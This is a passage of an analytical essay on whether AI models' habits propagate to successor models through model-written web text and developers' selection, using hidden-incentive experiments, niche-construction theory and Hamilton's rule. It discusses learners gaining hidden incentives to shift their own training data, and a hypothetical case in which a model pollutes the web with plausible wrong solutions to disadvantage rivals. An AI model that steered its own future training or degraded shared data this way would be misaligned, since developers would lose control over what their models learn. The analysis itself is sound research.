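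This route can have a large effect on what a corpus contains. When a filter keeps 9% of the tokens, a slight preference for worked solutions affects which pages make up that 9%. A1's published solutions, by contrast, can only add to the existing pages. The judges' grades also differ from people's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people grade 100 pages using the language model's instructions, and their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. These were the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages.

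If language models acting as judges favour their own writing, the two routes could reinforce each other. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* cites evidence that they do, and that they also favour longer answers. A filter trained on A1's grades might therefore keep more of A1's solutions than B1's. But this evidence comes from comparisons of answers, and a small classifier trained on thousands of A1's grades may not learn such a specific preference. A1 might also give high grades to solutions unlike its own. For example, it could grade worked solutions highly but write only bare results.

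The effect on scores can be modest. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) compares training on Python code that a language model had graded highly with training on code that had only passed an automatic style check. Selecting code by the model's grades added less than 1 point on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The researchers dropped the grading and had the model rewrite the code instead, which they found more effective for the cost. Rewriting gives the model more influence over the text, because its usual layout and style of explanation can appear in every document it rewrites.

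Developers use models this way to improve the data, but they often don't plan the particular preferences that come with the model. If A2 does well, its developer may keep A1's grades or rewriting instructions for the next run, along with any side effects.

### An experiment with and without one model's text

No published experiment appears to have trained a commercial model's successor with and without that model's text and compared the scores. Kovač and colleagues used a similar design, in which some runs included no model output. But their pool mixed text from four base models, and they measured the quality and variety of short posts rather than benchmark scores.

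A developer could not simply remove A1's text from a current crawl. Detectors can't tell A1's pages from those of other models, and they miss many machine-written pages altogether. It would be easier to begin with a crawl from before 2022, which contains very little model-written text, and add A1's answers in known amounts. Three versions of the training set would be enough:

- one with extra maths pages written by people
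- one with A1's worked solutions
- one with the same solutions cut down to their final results

Ordinary text would be added to the versions with shorter answers so that all three have the same total number of tokens. The developer would train successors on all three with the same recipe and compare their maths scores. The gap between the first two would show whether A1's solutions are better or worse than human text, and the gap between the last two would measure the effect of the habit. Repeating the final tests after brief training on their format, and with newly written questions, would show how much of the gain comes from each of the three causes.

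The main obstacle is cost. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation σ and the true difference is δ, each version needs about

n ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²

runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a 3-point difference takes about 7 runs per version and a half-point difference takes about 256. Runs on that scale are feasible only for small models. Even there, the amount of A1's text would have to be realistic, because a training set full of worked solutions would say little about a crawl in which they are rare.

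## Experiments in which choosing between learners rewards changing the data

In experiments with very small systems, selection has rewarded learners for changing their own future data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built tasks in which a learner could improve its later scores by altering the data it would receive. Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never did so, but many did when an outer loop repeatedly replaced the worst scorers with copies of the best. An earlier workshop version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* (2019), argued that meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another, can create such an incentive.

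Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learner's behaviour changes its own data. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for such a shift hidden if the shift would improve the learner's score but training doesn't lead the learner to cause it. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even when the scoring stays the same.

### Population-based training

The outer loop in most of these experiments was population-based training, which trains many learners side by side:

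1. Each learner trains separately for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. The outer loop compares the learners' scores.
3. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including both their weights and their settings, such as the learning rate.
4. It changes every learner's settings slightly at random and leaves the weights alone.

Population-based training repeats this cycle many times within one training run. It can also preserve the exact weights that caused a shift in the data, whereas many other forms of meta-learning adjust only the settings.

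This is very strong selection. If one learner in 1,000 has a trait that always puts it in the top fifth, and each top learner is copied once per cycle, the number of learners with the trait doubles each cycle until it exceeds 200. It then grows by 200 per cycle, and all 1,000 learners have the trait after 12 cycles in total.

### The prediction test

In the first test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Its guesses are ŷ₁ and ŷ₂. Both numbers come from bell curves centred on zero:

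y₁ ~ N(0, *s*σ²) and y₂ ~ N(0, 1),

where the second figure in each bracket is the variance. The state *s* is either 0 or 1, and the learner can't see it. If ŷ₂ is above 0.5, *s* will be 0 at the next step, and otherwise it will be 1.

The best guess at any single step is zero for both numbers. But a learner that guesses slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ makes the next y₁ exactly zero and therefore perfectly predictable. With ŷ₁ at zero, the two squared errors add up on average to

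*s*σ² + 1 + ŷ₂².

A learner that always guesses zero has an average error of σ² + 1. One that keeps ŷ₂ just above 0.5 has an average error of about 1.25, so it does better in the long run whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

Gradient descent doesn't exploit this opportunity. The slope of the current error with respect to ŷ₂ averages 2ŷ₂, so the average update always moves the guess towards zero. The calculation leaves out the guess's effect on the next state, just as A1's loss leaves out the effect of A1's weights on the next crawl.

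Learners without an outer loop passed the test by keeping ŷ₂ near zero. With population-based training and a large population, learners often failed it. They predicted y₂ less accurately, which made y₁ easier to predict. The outer loop scored each learner only by its loss at the last step of the interval and had no explicit rule favouring learners that changed the state.

### The prisoner's-dilemma test

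In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It can cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, whatever the previous move was, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −½.

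Krueger and colleagues trained the learners with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes rewarded moves more likely, and set it to ignore all future rewards. A learner therefore passed the test if it defected. Without an outer loop, the learners defected. Many learned to cooperate under population-based training, but only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough.

Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. They explain that a larger population is more likely to include an unusual learner that does well by cooperating, which the outer loop then copies. Each learner began with a random number θ from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and defected with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so about 1.4% of learners would cooperate more than 90% of the time from the start. The chance of having at least one such learner is 13% in a population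 of 10, 76% in one of 100 and almost 100% in one of 1,000.

Shorter intervals gave the outer loop more opportunities to copy these learners before their own training taught them to defect.

### Two reasons why selection favoured cooperation

One of the two mechanisms Krueger and colleagues propose is that the outer loop selects over a longer period than the inner training does. A learner's reward at the end of an interval depends partly on what it did earlier, so an outer loop can favour moves that increase later reward. To test this mechanism alone, they replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over the interval. Learners then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

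But population-based training also produced cooperation with an interval of a single step, so there must be another explanation. The second mechanism is a correlation between a learner's present habit and the conditions its past habit created. Let *p* be the probability that a learner cooperates now and *p′* the probability that it cooperated in the previous round. Its expected reward is

*p′* − *p*/2 − ½.

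Whatever a learner did in the past, cooperating less now earns more. But habits usually change little from one round to the next, so *p′* is close to *p* and the expected reward is about *p*/2 − ½. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time earns −0.05 per round on average, and one that cooperates 10% of the time earns −0.45. An outer loop that selects learners only by their latest reward will therefore usually keep the more cooperative one.

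For example, five learners have all been cooperating when one of them, A, switches to defecting. After each round, the outer loop copies one of the best learners over one of the worst.

| Round | A | B | C, D and E | Copying after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, ½ | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A over B |
| 2 | Defects, −½ | Defects, ½ | Cooperate, 0 | B over A |
| 3 | Defects, −½ | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | C over A |
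| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | C over A |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −½ | Cooperate, 0 | C over B |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | C over B |

Krueger and colleagues describe the first two rounds and write that the cycle then repeats. But if their rules run for more rounds, the defectors disappear. Defection spreads at first because each new defector benefits from the cooperation that came before it. Once both defectors play against their own past defections, they score worse than the cooperators, and the outer loop replaces them.

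Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning to test the correlation without any outer loop. This algorithm estimates the average reward for each move and usually chooses the move with the higher estimate. Here it ignored future rewards and chose at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, and in some runs it was still doing so after 50,000 steps. In those 10 runs, the estimates for the two moves stayed close, at about −0.07. In the others, the estimate was about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, so the learner defected.

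The correlation can keep the estimates close together because a learner that starts defecting soon faces the effects of its own defections. This lowers its estimate for defecting, and it returns to cooperating. Krueger and colleagues got this result only when they gave each learner an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set the first state to "cooperated". Without this preparation, every learner came to defect.

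The correlation is the more relevant mechanism for language models because it doesn't require developers to plan ahead. A developer that compares A2 with B2 on today's benchmarks sees a single result. If A2 benefits from A1's worked solutions and still shows its own steps, choosing A2 also preserves the habit of showing steps, which helped produce its score.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again with context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. With ten learners and ten copies, for example, each learner takes one step and then moves to the next copy. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's score comparisons, no learner returns to the same copy before the next comparison.

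In the prisoner's-dilemma test, a learner then plays against a move that another learner made. Let *q* be the probability that the other learner cooperated. The expected reward becomes

*q* − *p*/2 − ½.

Cooperating now only lowers a learner's reward, and the next learner gets the benefit. If *q* is 0.5, the expected reward is −0.45 for a learner that cooperates 90% of the time and −0.05 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. Swapping has exactly reversed their earlier scores, so the outer loop now favours defection. A public web that every developer crawls works similarly, because B2 can train on the text A1 left there.

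Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners without an outer loop, in both the prediction test and the prisoner's dilemma. It also stopped the Q-learning runs from settling on cooperation. It worked less well with a small population and a short interval. With ten learners and an interval of one step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### The simulated news recommender

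The third experiment is a simple model of a website that recommends news articles, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user arrives, a small neural network chooses which type of article to show at the top, and the user clicks on an article. The network trains to predict the clicks.

Each recommendation also changes the users. Let *g* be the loyalty of the arriving user's type and *W* that type's interest in the article at the top. After each visit, the simulation makes two changes:

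*g* → *g* + 0.03 × *W*
*W* → *W* + 0.003

It then rescales that type's interests to keep their overall size the same. Users who like what they see return more often, and any article shown at the top becomes more interesting to the users who saw it. A recommender can therefore become more accurate by learning users' tastes, by strengthening tastes it already predicts well, or by increasing the share of predictable users on the site.

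Loyalty can change the audience quickly. For example, if a type's interest in the top article stays at 0.5, its loyalty rises by 1.5 over 100 visits. The chance that a user of that type arrives is proportional to e^*g*, where *g* is the type's loyalty, so the type becomes about 4.5 times as common relative to one whose loyalty has not changed.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders in each, using the same random seeds with and without population-based training. Every ten steps, population-based training replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. Each recommender had its own copy of the users, and these copies began identical and then diverged.

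Selection made the recommenders more accurate and sped up their training. The mix of users and their interests changed faster, and the interests also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the site.

A more accurate recommender might change its users more even without selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the changes at equal levels of accuracy. Recommenders trained with selection changed users less than the others did at low accuracy, and more only when accuracy was above 60%. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive. If the same holds for language models, a habit's effect on data would matter little until successors were good enough at learning from that data.

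Krueger and colleagues built the shift into the simulation to see whether selection would increase it, so the experiment doesn't show how common such shifts are on real websites. They report that the results depend on a roughly even mix of user types at the start and on loyalty changing faster than interests. They suspect that if interests change too quickly, recommenders can't adapt fast enough to benefit from the change.

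Context swapping did not work here. With population-based training, it had no significant effect on how fast or how far the users changed. Without population-based training, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable for this task because the best recommendation may differ between copies once the users have diverged. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, all copies have the same rules and differ only in the previous move.

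The failure also leaves some doubt about why the users changed more under selection. There were 20 recommenders and only ten steps between comparisons, so when a recommender changed its users, swapping should have passed most of the benefit to others. If rewards for a recommender's own past effects caused the extra change, swapping should have reduced it. Selection may have increased the change in some other way, or the differences between the copies may have disrupted the test.

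### Selecting recipes that change the training data

In Dalla Riva's Lisp experiment, described earlier, α was the share of training code that kept its brackets. Over 25 generations, selection on test results raised its average from 0.47 to 0.89. Dalla Riva also trained models at fixed values of α to measure how it affected test scores.

The score measured how much better a model predicted properly bracketed code than shuffled code. With no bracketed code in training, the score was −0.002, so the model predicted both about equally well. The score rose to 0.46 when α was 0.1 and to 0.78 when α was 1, so more than half of the gain came from the first tenth of bracketed code.

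A short formula gives the effect of one round of selection. If *f* is a recipe's fitness, meaning its relative chance of becoming a parent, then

average α of parents − average α of all recipes = Cov(*f*, α) / average *f*.

The covariance, Cov(*f*, α), is positive if recipes with more bracketed code tend to be fitter. For example, if half of the recipes have an α of 0.4 and a fitness of 0.9, and the other half have an α of 0.6 and a fitness of 1.1, the covariance is 0.01 and the average fitness is 1. The average α therefore rises from 0.50 among all recipes to 0.51 among the parents. In the experiment, average α rose by about 0.017 per generation. The rise was uneven, but the parents' average was at least as high as the population's in nearly every generation.

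An earlier version of the task gave a similar result, with average α rising from 0.46 to 0.92. In that version, α controlled how much of the training code came with a label for whether its brackets balanced, and the models were tested on giving the same label. The training data therefore contained direct practice for the test. The later version removed the labels, so its models could learn about brackets only by predicting code.

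Selection raises α only if more of the chosen data improves the test score. Dalla Riva notes that this condition can fail, for instance if the added data damages other abilities or improves a proxy for performance while worsening actual performance.

The experiment shows that choosing models by their results can change later generations' training data even though no model is trained to change it. But the recipe sets the data directly, so a model benefits immediately from its own recipe's data, whereas A1's worked solutions can help only a later model.

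Dalla Riva's mathematics also assumes that a lineage's fitness doesn't depend on which other lineages exist. The theory allows some dependence, but Dalla Riva counts it as a serious failure if the mix of lineages changes which one is fittest. Text on the web could cause this problem, because A1 adds little by publishing more worked solutions if most rival models already publish them.

### Differences from commercial model development

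No one appears to have published a replication of the hidden-incentive tests with large language models. Commercial development differs from both sets of experiments, mostly in ways that weaken selection.

| | Krueger and colleagues | Dalla Riva | Commercial development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of selection | As often as every training step | 25 generations | One comparison of successors per generation |
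| Candidates | 10 to 1,000 learners | Recipes for very small models | Two to a few dozen lineages |
| What the next round inherits | Exact copies of the weights | Recipes with random changes | Edited recipes, usually with new weights |
| What changes the data | The learner's own output | A setting in the recipe | Model-written text mixed with other text |
| Delay before the benefit | One step | None | One generation |

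The number of generations may be the largest difference. If a developer began one pretraining run a year, 25 generations would take 25 years. A strongly favoured trait could take over a population of 1,000 learners in 12 cycles, but even that would take 12 years, and developers choose much less consistently than a rule that always replaces the worst fifth.

Small populations also offer less variety. In a group of six learners, there is only about an 8% chance that at least one starts out cooperating more than 90% of the time. A rare data-shaping trait might therefore never appear in any of the competing lineages, though this matters less for common habits such as showing the steps. With so few candidates, chance events such as a cancelled project can also outweigh a small advantage.

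Exact copying makes the correlation mechanism especially strong in population-based training, because a copied learner behaves just like its parent until further training changes it. A2, however, may inherit only part of A1's habit. If so, A2 could still benefit fully from the text A1 wrote, but choosing it over B2 would do less to preserve the habit. In the invented example used earlier to estimate heritability, a 60-point difference between parents shrank to 24 points between their successors.

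The delay between A1 and A2 gives a developer time to replace the benchmarks, filter out A1's text or train the habit away. Any of these changes could stop the habit from leading to its later benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the rules never change and the reward for cooperating arrives in the next round.

A closer test could combine the two designs. Researchers could train a population of small language models whose recipes differ in how often they teach a model to show its steps. Each model would write part of the next generation's training text, and the researchers would select recipes by maths scores. In one version, each lineage would train on its own predecessor's text. In the other, researchers would shuffle the text between lineages, as in context swapping. If showing steps spread faster in the first version, the difference would come from lineages benefiting from their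 own text. If it spread equally fast in both, the spread would have another cause, such as a direct effect of showing steps on maths scores.

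## Whether the benefit stays with the lineage that produced it

When model A1's worked solutions appear on public web pages, both its successor A2 and B2, a model from another lineage, can train on them. The solutions can favour lineage A only if they help A2 more than B2.

### Why a shared gain cancels

Suppose some lineages have the habit (the carriers) and others don't. Worked solutions on the web raise the fitness of every lineage by B, and the habit costs each carrier c, perhaps because long answers are expensive to produce. If fitness is otherwise 1, carriers have a fitness of 1 + B − c and non-carriers have 1 + B. When carriers make up a fraction *p* of the lineages, that fraction changes in one generation by

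Δ*p* = −*p*(1 − *p*)c / (1 + B − *p*c).

B appears only in the denominator, so a larger B slightly reduces the effect of the cost. If half the lineages are carriers and the cost is 0.01, the carriers' share falls from 50% to about 49.8%, whether B is 0.1 or 0.2. If the cost is zero, their share stays at 50%.

B can grow as more lineages adopt the habit and publish worked solutions. But at any given time B is the same for carriers and non-carriers, so a habit that disadvantages its carriers declines even if every developer would be better off with more worked solutions on the web. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* (Lehtonen and Otsuka, 2023) calls this kind of outcome a tragedy of the commons, in which competition damages an environment everyone depends on.

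In the context-swapping tests by Krueger and colleagues, the benefit went to another learner. On the web, A2 can still use A1's text, but so can its rivals.

### Niche construction

Biologists call the ways organisms change the environment they and later generations live in niche construction. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman developed much of the theory. Earthworms alter the soil's structure and chemistry by burrowing, and beavers can inherit dams that are hundreds of years old. According to *What's new about niche construction theory?*, Dawkins called such dams extended phenotypes, meaning adaptations outside the organism's body. Dalla Riva describes model-written text returning to training data as niche construction too, and warns that later models may become faithful to a world that models partly made.

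Much of the theory concerns how a changed environment affects selection on other traits. *Evolutionary models of niche construction* lists a 1999 model by Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman that follows two genes as a resource renews and runs down. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) write in *An introduction to niche construction theory* that niche construction can allow otherwise harmful genes to take over a population. A1's worked solutions might similarly change which filters or architectures do best in the next generation. A1's text would then have caused selection, but not in favour of showing the steps.

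Lehmann (2008), in *The Adaptive Dynamics of Niche Constructing Traits in Spatially Subdivided Populations*, asked when selection favours a trait that changes the environment. In a population where everyone mixes freely, the trait's later effects on the environment don't influence selection. A gene spreads if it gives its carrier more offspring than the alternative gene would, even if it eventually ruins the environment and drives the population to extinction.

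### Hamilton's rule

A trait's later effects can affect selection for that trait if they fall more often on carriers than on non-carriers. Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why organisms help relatives even when helping reduces their own reproduction, makes this condition exact.

Let *x* be 1 if a model has the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and let *y* be the amount of useful text from earlier carriers in its training data. If each unit of that text adds *b* to fitness, then

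*w* = *w*₀ − c*x* + *by*,

where *w*₀ is the fitness that all models have in common. Lehtonen and Otsuka derive Hamilton's rule from the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change. If successors inherit the habit faithfully, the average of *x* changes in one generation by Cov(*w*, *x*) divided by average fitness. Substituting the expression for *w* gives

Δx̄ = [−c Var(*x*) + *b* Cov(*y*, *x*)] / w̄ = (Var(*x*) / w̄)(*rb* − c),

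where *r* = Cov(*y*, *x*) / Var(*x*). The common term *w*₀ disappears because it doesn't vary between models. Since Var(*x*) and w̄ are positive, the habit spreads only if *rb* is greater than c.

In biology, *r* measures relatedness. For a habit that a model either has or lacks, *r* is the average of *y* among models with the habit minus the average among models without it. If all developers train on the same public text, *y* is the same for every model and *r* is zero, so only the cost term remains.

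The value of *r* also depends on whether successors keep the habit. Suppose three of six earlier models showed their steps, and each left one unit of worked solutions that only its own successor can use. Two of those successors keep the habit and one loses it. The two successors with the habit have one unit each. The four without it average a quarter of a unit, because one of them still benefits from its predecessor's text. The difference, 0.75, is *r*. If *b* is 0.04 and *c* is 0.01, then *rb* is 0.03, which is greater than *c*, so selection favours the habit.

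### Effects after the actor's death

Lehmann's model applies the same reasoning to effects that outlast the individual responsible. Individuals live in groups of N, and their offspring may stay or move to another group. With many groups, a trait that costs its carrier c spreads if

−c + (1/N) Σ E(*j*, *t*) · P(*j*, *t*) > 0.

E(*j*, *t*) is the trait's effect on the reproduction of the individuals at place *j* after *t* generations. P(*j*, *t*) is the probability that one of them inherited its gene from someone who bred in the carrier's group, so P/N is the probability that it inherited the gene from the carrier. The sum covers all places and all later generations.

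When offspring stay close to home, a carrier's descendants are likely to live in the environment it improved. They benefit less if they move farther away or the improvement fades sooner. If the improvement is gone by the next generation, a trait that reduces its carrier's own reproduction can't spread.

Lehmann also considered individuals that eat less so that more food remains for later generations. Such restraint spreads only if it leaves more food for the future than the individual gives up. Selection is less likely to favour this restraint when individuals feed over a wide area, because the food they leave is then less likely to go to their own descendants. Commercial crawlers are like individuals that feed over a very wide area, since they can all visit the same public sites.

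Having few competitors doesn't solve the problem. If six lineages train on the same crawl, A2 gets a sixth of the total benefit of A1's text, but so does each of its five rivals. A2 would have an advantage only if it benefited more than they did.

Under the rule, harmful effects can also be an advantage, because *rb* is positive when both *r* and *b* are negative. Mullon, Peña and Lehmann (2024), in *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, modelled individuals that reduce their own fitness to produce something that lasts and can drift, such as a shared resource or a toxic compound. They found that selection readily favours posthumous spite, meaning harm to others after the individual that caused it has died. Whether selection favours help or harm depends on whether the substance tends to end up where its producer's descendants live.

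A language model's habit could make every web crawl worse and still help its own lineage relative to others. This could happen if A1 filled the web with plausible but wrong solutions and A's developer used its chat logs to remove those solutions from A2's training data. B's developer, without those logs, would train on the errors. This case is hypothetical, and it requires A's developer to recognise its own model's text better than others can.

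### The private share

The private share, *k*, is the part of a trait's data benefit that its own lineage gets over and above what rivals get. If the text raises the fitness of its own lineage by B, it raises that of rivals by (1 − *k*)B. Carriers then have a fitness of 1 + B − c and non-carriers have 1 + (1 − *k*)B, so the difference is

*k*B − c.

The habit spreads only if *k*B, the part of the benefit that stays with the lineage, is greater than the cost. This is Hamilton's rule with *k*B in place of *rb*.

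In the earlier example, A1's worked solutions raise A2's maths score from 70 to 74 and B2's from 70 to 71. The private share is (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75. If both score 74, the share is zero. If B2 scores 75, it is −0.25, and A1's habit has helped the rival more than its own lineage. If A2 gains nothing, the fraction is undefined, and the two gains have to be compared directly.

### Usage logs and generated data

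A developer's clearest advantage is data that never reaches the public web. Vu and colleagues reviewed developers' disclosures about their training data. The documentation for Meta's Llama 4 lists information from the company's products and services. Microsoft used synthetic "textbook" data for Phi-1.5 and Phi-2, and fine-tuned a later Phi model on proprietary synthetic data to fill gaps in its mathematical reasoning. Developers that test models on Chatbot Arena also receive users' prompts. In the goblin case, OpenAI reused its models' answers.

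These examples show that private data passes from one model to the next, but not that an earlier model's habits made the data more useful. A model's habit of showing its steps could have that effect. A user who sees A1's full working can point to the line with the mistake, whereas B1's user can report only that the result is wrong. A's developer would then have better examples for training A2. Because rivals don't have these conversations, *k* for this part of the benefit could be close to 1.

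But a developer can also ask its model for worked solutions whenever it needs training data, so B's developer could get them from B1 even though B1 gives users only results. A company with more users will also have more logs, whatever its model's habits are. To show that the habit of writing out steps helped, a developer would need logs from two versions of the same model, one with the habit and one without, with similar users and equal numbers of conversations.

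Rivals can also get some of this text before it appears on the web. If A1 is open to the public, B's developer can ask it maths questions and save the answers. Developers also share generated data and filtered corpora, as with A.X K2. The more such data they exchange, the smaller the proportion that stays private.

### Shared base models and tokenizers

A1's text might help A2 more than B2 because A1 and A2 are built alike. For instance, the letter-counting skill described earlier passed only between models with the same base. Such a benefit would stay mostly within the lineage as long as nobody else could use the base model.

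But A2 has a new base model, so this is more likely to matter between two releases of the same generation. If the developer publishes the base model's weights, other companies can build on it and get the same benefit. Ordinary worked solutions depend much less on a shared base, because any model can learn from their meaning.

Sharing a tokenizer probably makes little difference, because web pages store text as characters, which each developer's tokenizer splits into tokens again. A1 might space out digits to suit its own tokenizer, so that a calculation becomes a few familiar tokens for A2 but many fragments for B2. But that would help only with certain kinds of text, and B's developer could reformat the numbers before training.

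### Recipes tuned to a house style

A's recipe may also make better use of worked solutions than B's. Its filters may keep more of them, and its post-training may teach the model to apply what it learned from them. Suppose researchers train four models, using each developer's recipe once on a crawl that contains A1's solutions and once on a crawl that doesn't. The maths scores below are invented.

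| Recipe | Crawl without A1's solutions | Crawl with A1's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| A's | 70 | 74 |
| B's | 70 | 73 |

A1's solutions add 4 points with A's recipe and 3 with B's, so the private share is 0.25. Comparing only the two models trained with the solutions would not be enough, because A's recipe might produce models that are better at maths even without them.

Biological theory offers some support for this mechanism. Laland, Matthews and Feldman cite work in which traits that change the environment spread to the whole population because they become associated with traits that benefit from the change. Similarly, the habit of showing the steps could become associated with a filter or post-training method that makes good use of worked solutions.

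A filter trained on A1's grades, like the one Llama 2 helped train for Llama 3, might favour A1's style. But a filter that keeps clear explanations would also keep those written by people and rival models.

A recipe is also easier for competitors to copy than years of private chat logs. If B's developer copies only A's filters and methods for using worked solutions, the private share falls. If it also copies the habit, B becomes a carrier, and the habit has spread by imitation between developers even if neither lineage had an advantage.

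### Models trained on one another's outputs

Vu and colleagues, whose mathematical model appeared earlier, also ran experiments that show how far such gains can spread to rivals. They started with two copies of the same pretrained model. They trained one on a private set of science questions, the other on a private set of maths problems, and both on the same collection of books. In each later round, the models completed prompts from the private datasets, and the researchers pooled all the resulting text.

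In the main version, half of each model's training data came from the pool and half from its original data, so text from the other model made up about a quarter of each training set. In the comparison version, the models trained only on their original data. The smaller models went through 15 rounds and the largest went through 8.

The table gives the final prediction loss (lower is better). The specialist is the model with private data on that subject, and the rival is the other model.

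| Starting model | Subject | Specialist without pool | Specialist with pool | Rival without pool | Rival with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | Maths | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| OPT-350m | Science | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Maths | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Science | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Maths | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Science | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

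The pool lowered the rival's loss by between 0.9 and 1.7 but did not improve the specialist's, leaving a gap of only 0.1 or 0.2 between them. Adding a third model, trained on reasoning questions, didn't change the pattern. In the OPT version with three models, the maths specialist finished with a loss of 1.7 and both rivals with 1.9.

If developers chose between these models by their maths or science scores, the pool would have removed most of the specialist's lead. Publishing the text brought the specialist's lineage no gain and helped its competitor. The private share can therefore be zero or negative even when the text is very useful.

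The specialist gained so little for an unusual reason. It kept training on its own original examples, so it learned little more from text based on them. A2 might gain more from A1's worked solutions if A's developer had no private copy of similar material. But B2 could use the same solutions, so the private share would still be zero unless A's recipe or base model gave A2 an advantage.

The experiment doesn't test all the ways a private share of the benefit could arise. Both models came from the same base, and training treated all the text in the pool alike, whichever model had written it. The text was also much more concentrated than it would be on the web, where a rival's solutions may make up a tiny part of the crawl. The researchers measured prediction loss on small fine-tuned models, so the results don't show how much a new commercial model's benchmark score would change.

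When the models trained only on the pool of shared model output after the first round, the rival usually still improved at the specialist's subject, but the specialist got worse at it. With the OPT models, for example, the specialist's maths loss rose from 1.8 to 2.2 while the rival's fell from 3.1 to 2.2, which eliminated the specialist's lead.

### Selection and change in the common data

A habit can become more common because developers keep more of the lineages that have it, or because all lineages change together. Suppose three lineages show the steps in 80% of answers and three do so in 20%, for an average of 50%. If one of the 20% lineages ends and a new branch of an 80% lineage replaces it, the average rises to 60%, although no lineage has changed its habit. The average also rises to 60% if all six lineages continue and a new crawl makes every successor show the steps 10 percentage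 points more often.

The full Price equation separates the two:

Δx̄ = Cov(*w*, *x*) / w̄ + average(*w* · Δ*x*) / w̄.

Here *x* is how often a model shows its steps, *w* is its number of successors and Δ*x* is the average difference between those successors and their parent. The covariance term measures the effect of some lineages having more successors than others, and the other term measures change within lineages. The covariance term is 10 points and the other is 0 when a branch replaces a terse lineage, and the values are reversed when the common data changes. A survey of only the newest models would find 60% in both cases, so researchers need to compare each model with its predecessor.

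If many of A1's worked solutions end up on the web, later models may imitate them simply because they are in the shared training data, even if no developer compares any scores. A useless or harmful habit could spread the same way if filters let the text through.

Vu and colleagues did not select between models, but the models still grew more alike. They measured how similar two Llama models' answers were, on a scale where 1 means the answers' numerical representations point in the same direction. On prompts from the books that both models trained on, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.64 with the pool, and to 0.59 even without it. On science prompts, it rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with the pool but fell to 0.70 without it.

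The two terms can also have opposite signs. In another invented case, worked solutions on the public web make every successor show its steps 10 points more often, while the cost of long answers leads developers to drop some of the lineages that show their steps most often. If this selection between lineages lowers the average by 1 point, the habit still becomes 9 points more common.

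## Traits kept on purpose, by accident or for their effect on data

Developers usually choose a model for a few of its traits and get all the others with it, so their choices can spread a habit that nobody asked for or noticed. The comparison with natural selection is useful for habits like these. It adds nothing when engineers design a trait on purpose, for example if A2 shows its steps because A's developer wanted it to.

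### Unconscious selection

Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine?* how Darwin led his readers to natural selection in stages. He began with methodical selection, in which breeders work towards a trait they have in mind. He then described unconscious selection, in which people breed from the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. For example, a farmer who only wants more wool might breed every year from the sheep with the heaviest fleeces. After several decades, the flock may also differ from a neighbour's in build and temper, although neither farmer planned it.

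A developer that prefers A2 to B2 for its maths score also unconsciously selects whatever produced that score. If part of A2's lead comes from A1's worked solutions, the choice preserves the habit that led A1 to write them. Darwin wrote that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and here the developer can see A2's score but not A1's contribution to it.

Design is the better explanation when engineers know what causes a trait. Boudry and Friederich point out that people can direct both the making of new variants and the choice between them, and they think the choice matters more. An engineer who knows that worked solutions improve a model's maths can add a million of them to the training data. The outcome then depends very little on what A1 happened to leave on the web.

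### Hitchhiking

Hitchhiking occurs when a trait spreads because it is found together with another trait that selection favours. Suppose developers compare ten recipes, and five of them use a new training method that improves maths. Four of those five also train the model to show its steps, because the same team wrote both parts. Only one of the other five does. If the developers keep the five recipes with the new method, the share that train the model to show its steps rises from 50% to 80%, although showing steps had no effect on any score.

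The covariance term of the Price equation gives the same result. Let *m* be 1 for a recipe with the new method and 0 otherwise, let *x* do the same for the habit, and let fitness be *w* = *w*₀ + *bm*. Then

Cov(*w*, *x*) = *b* Cov(*m*, *x*).

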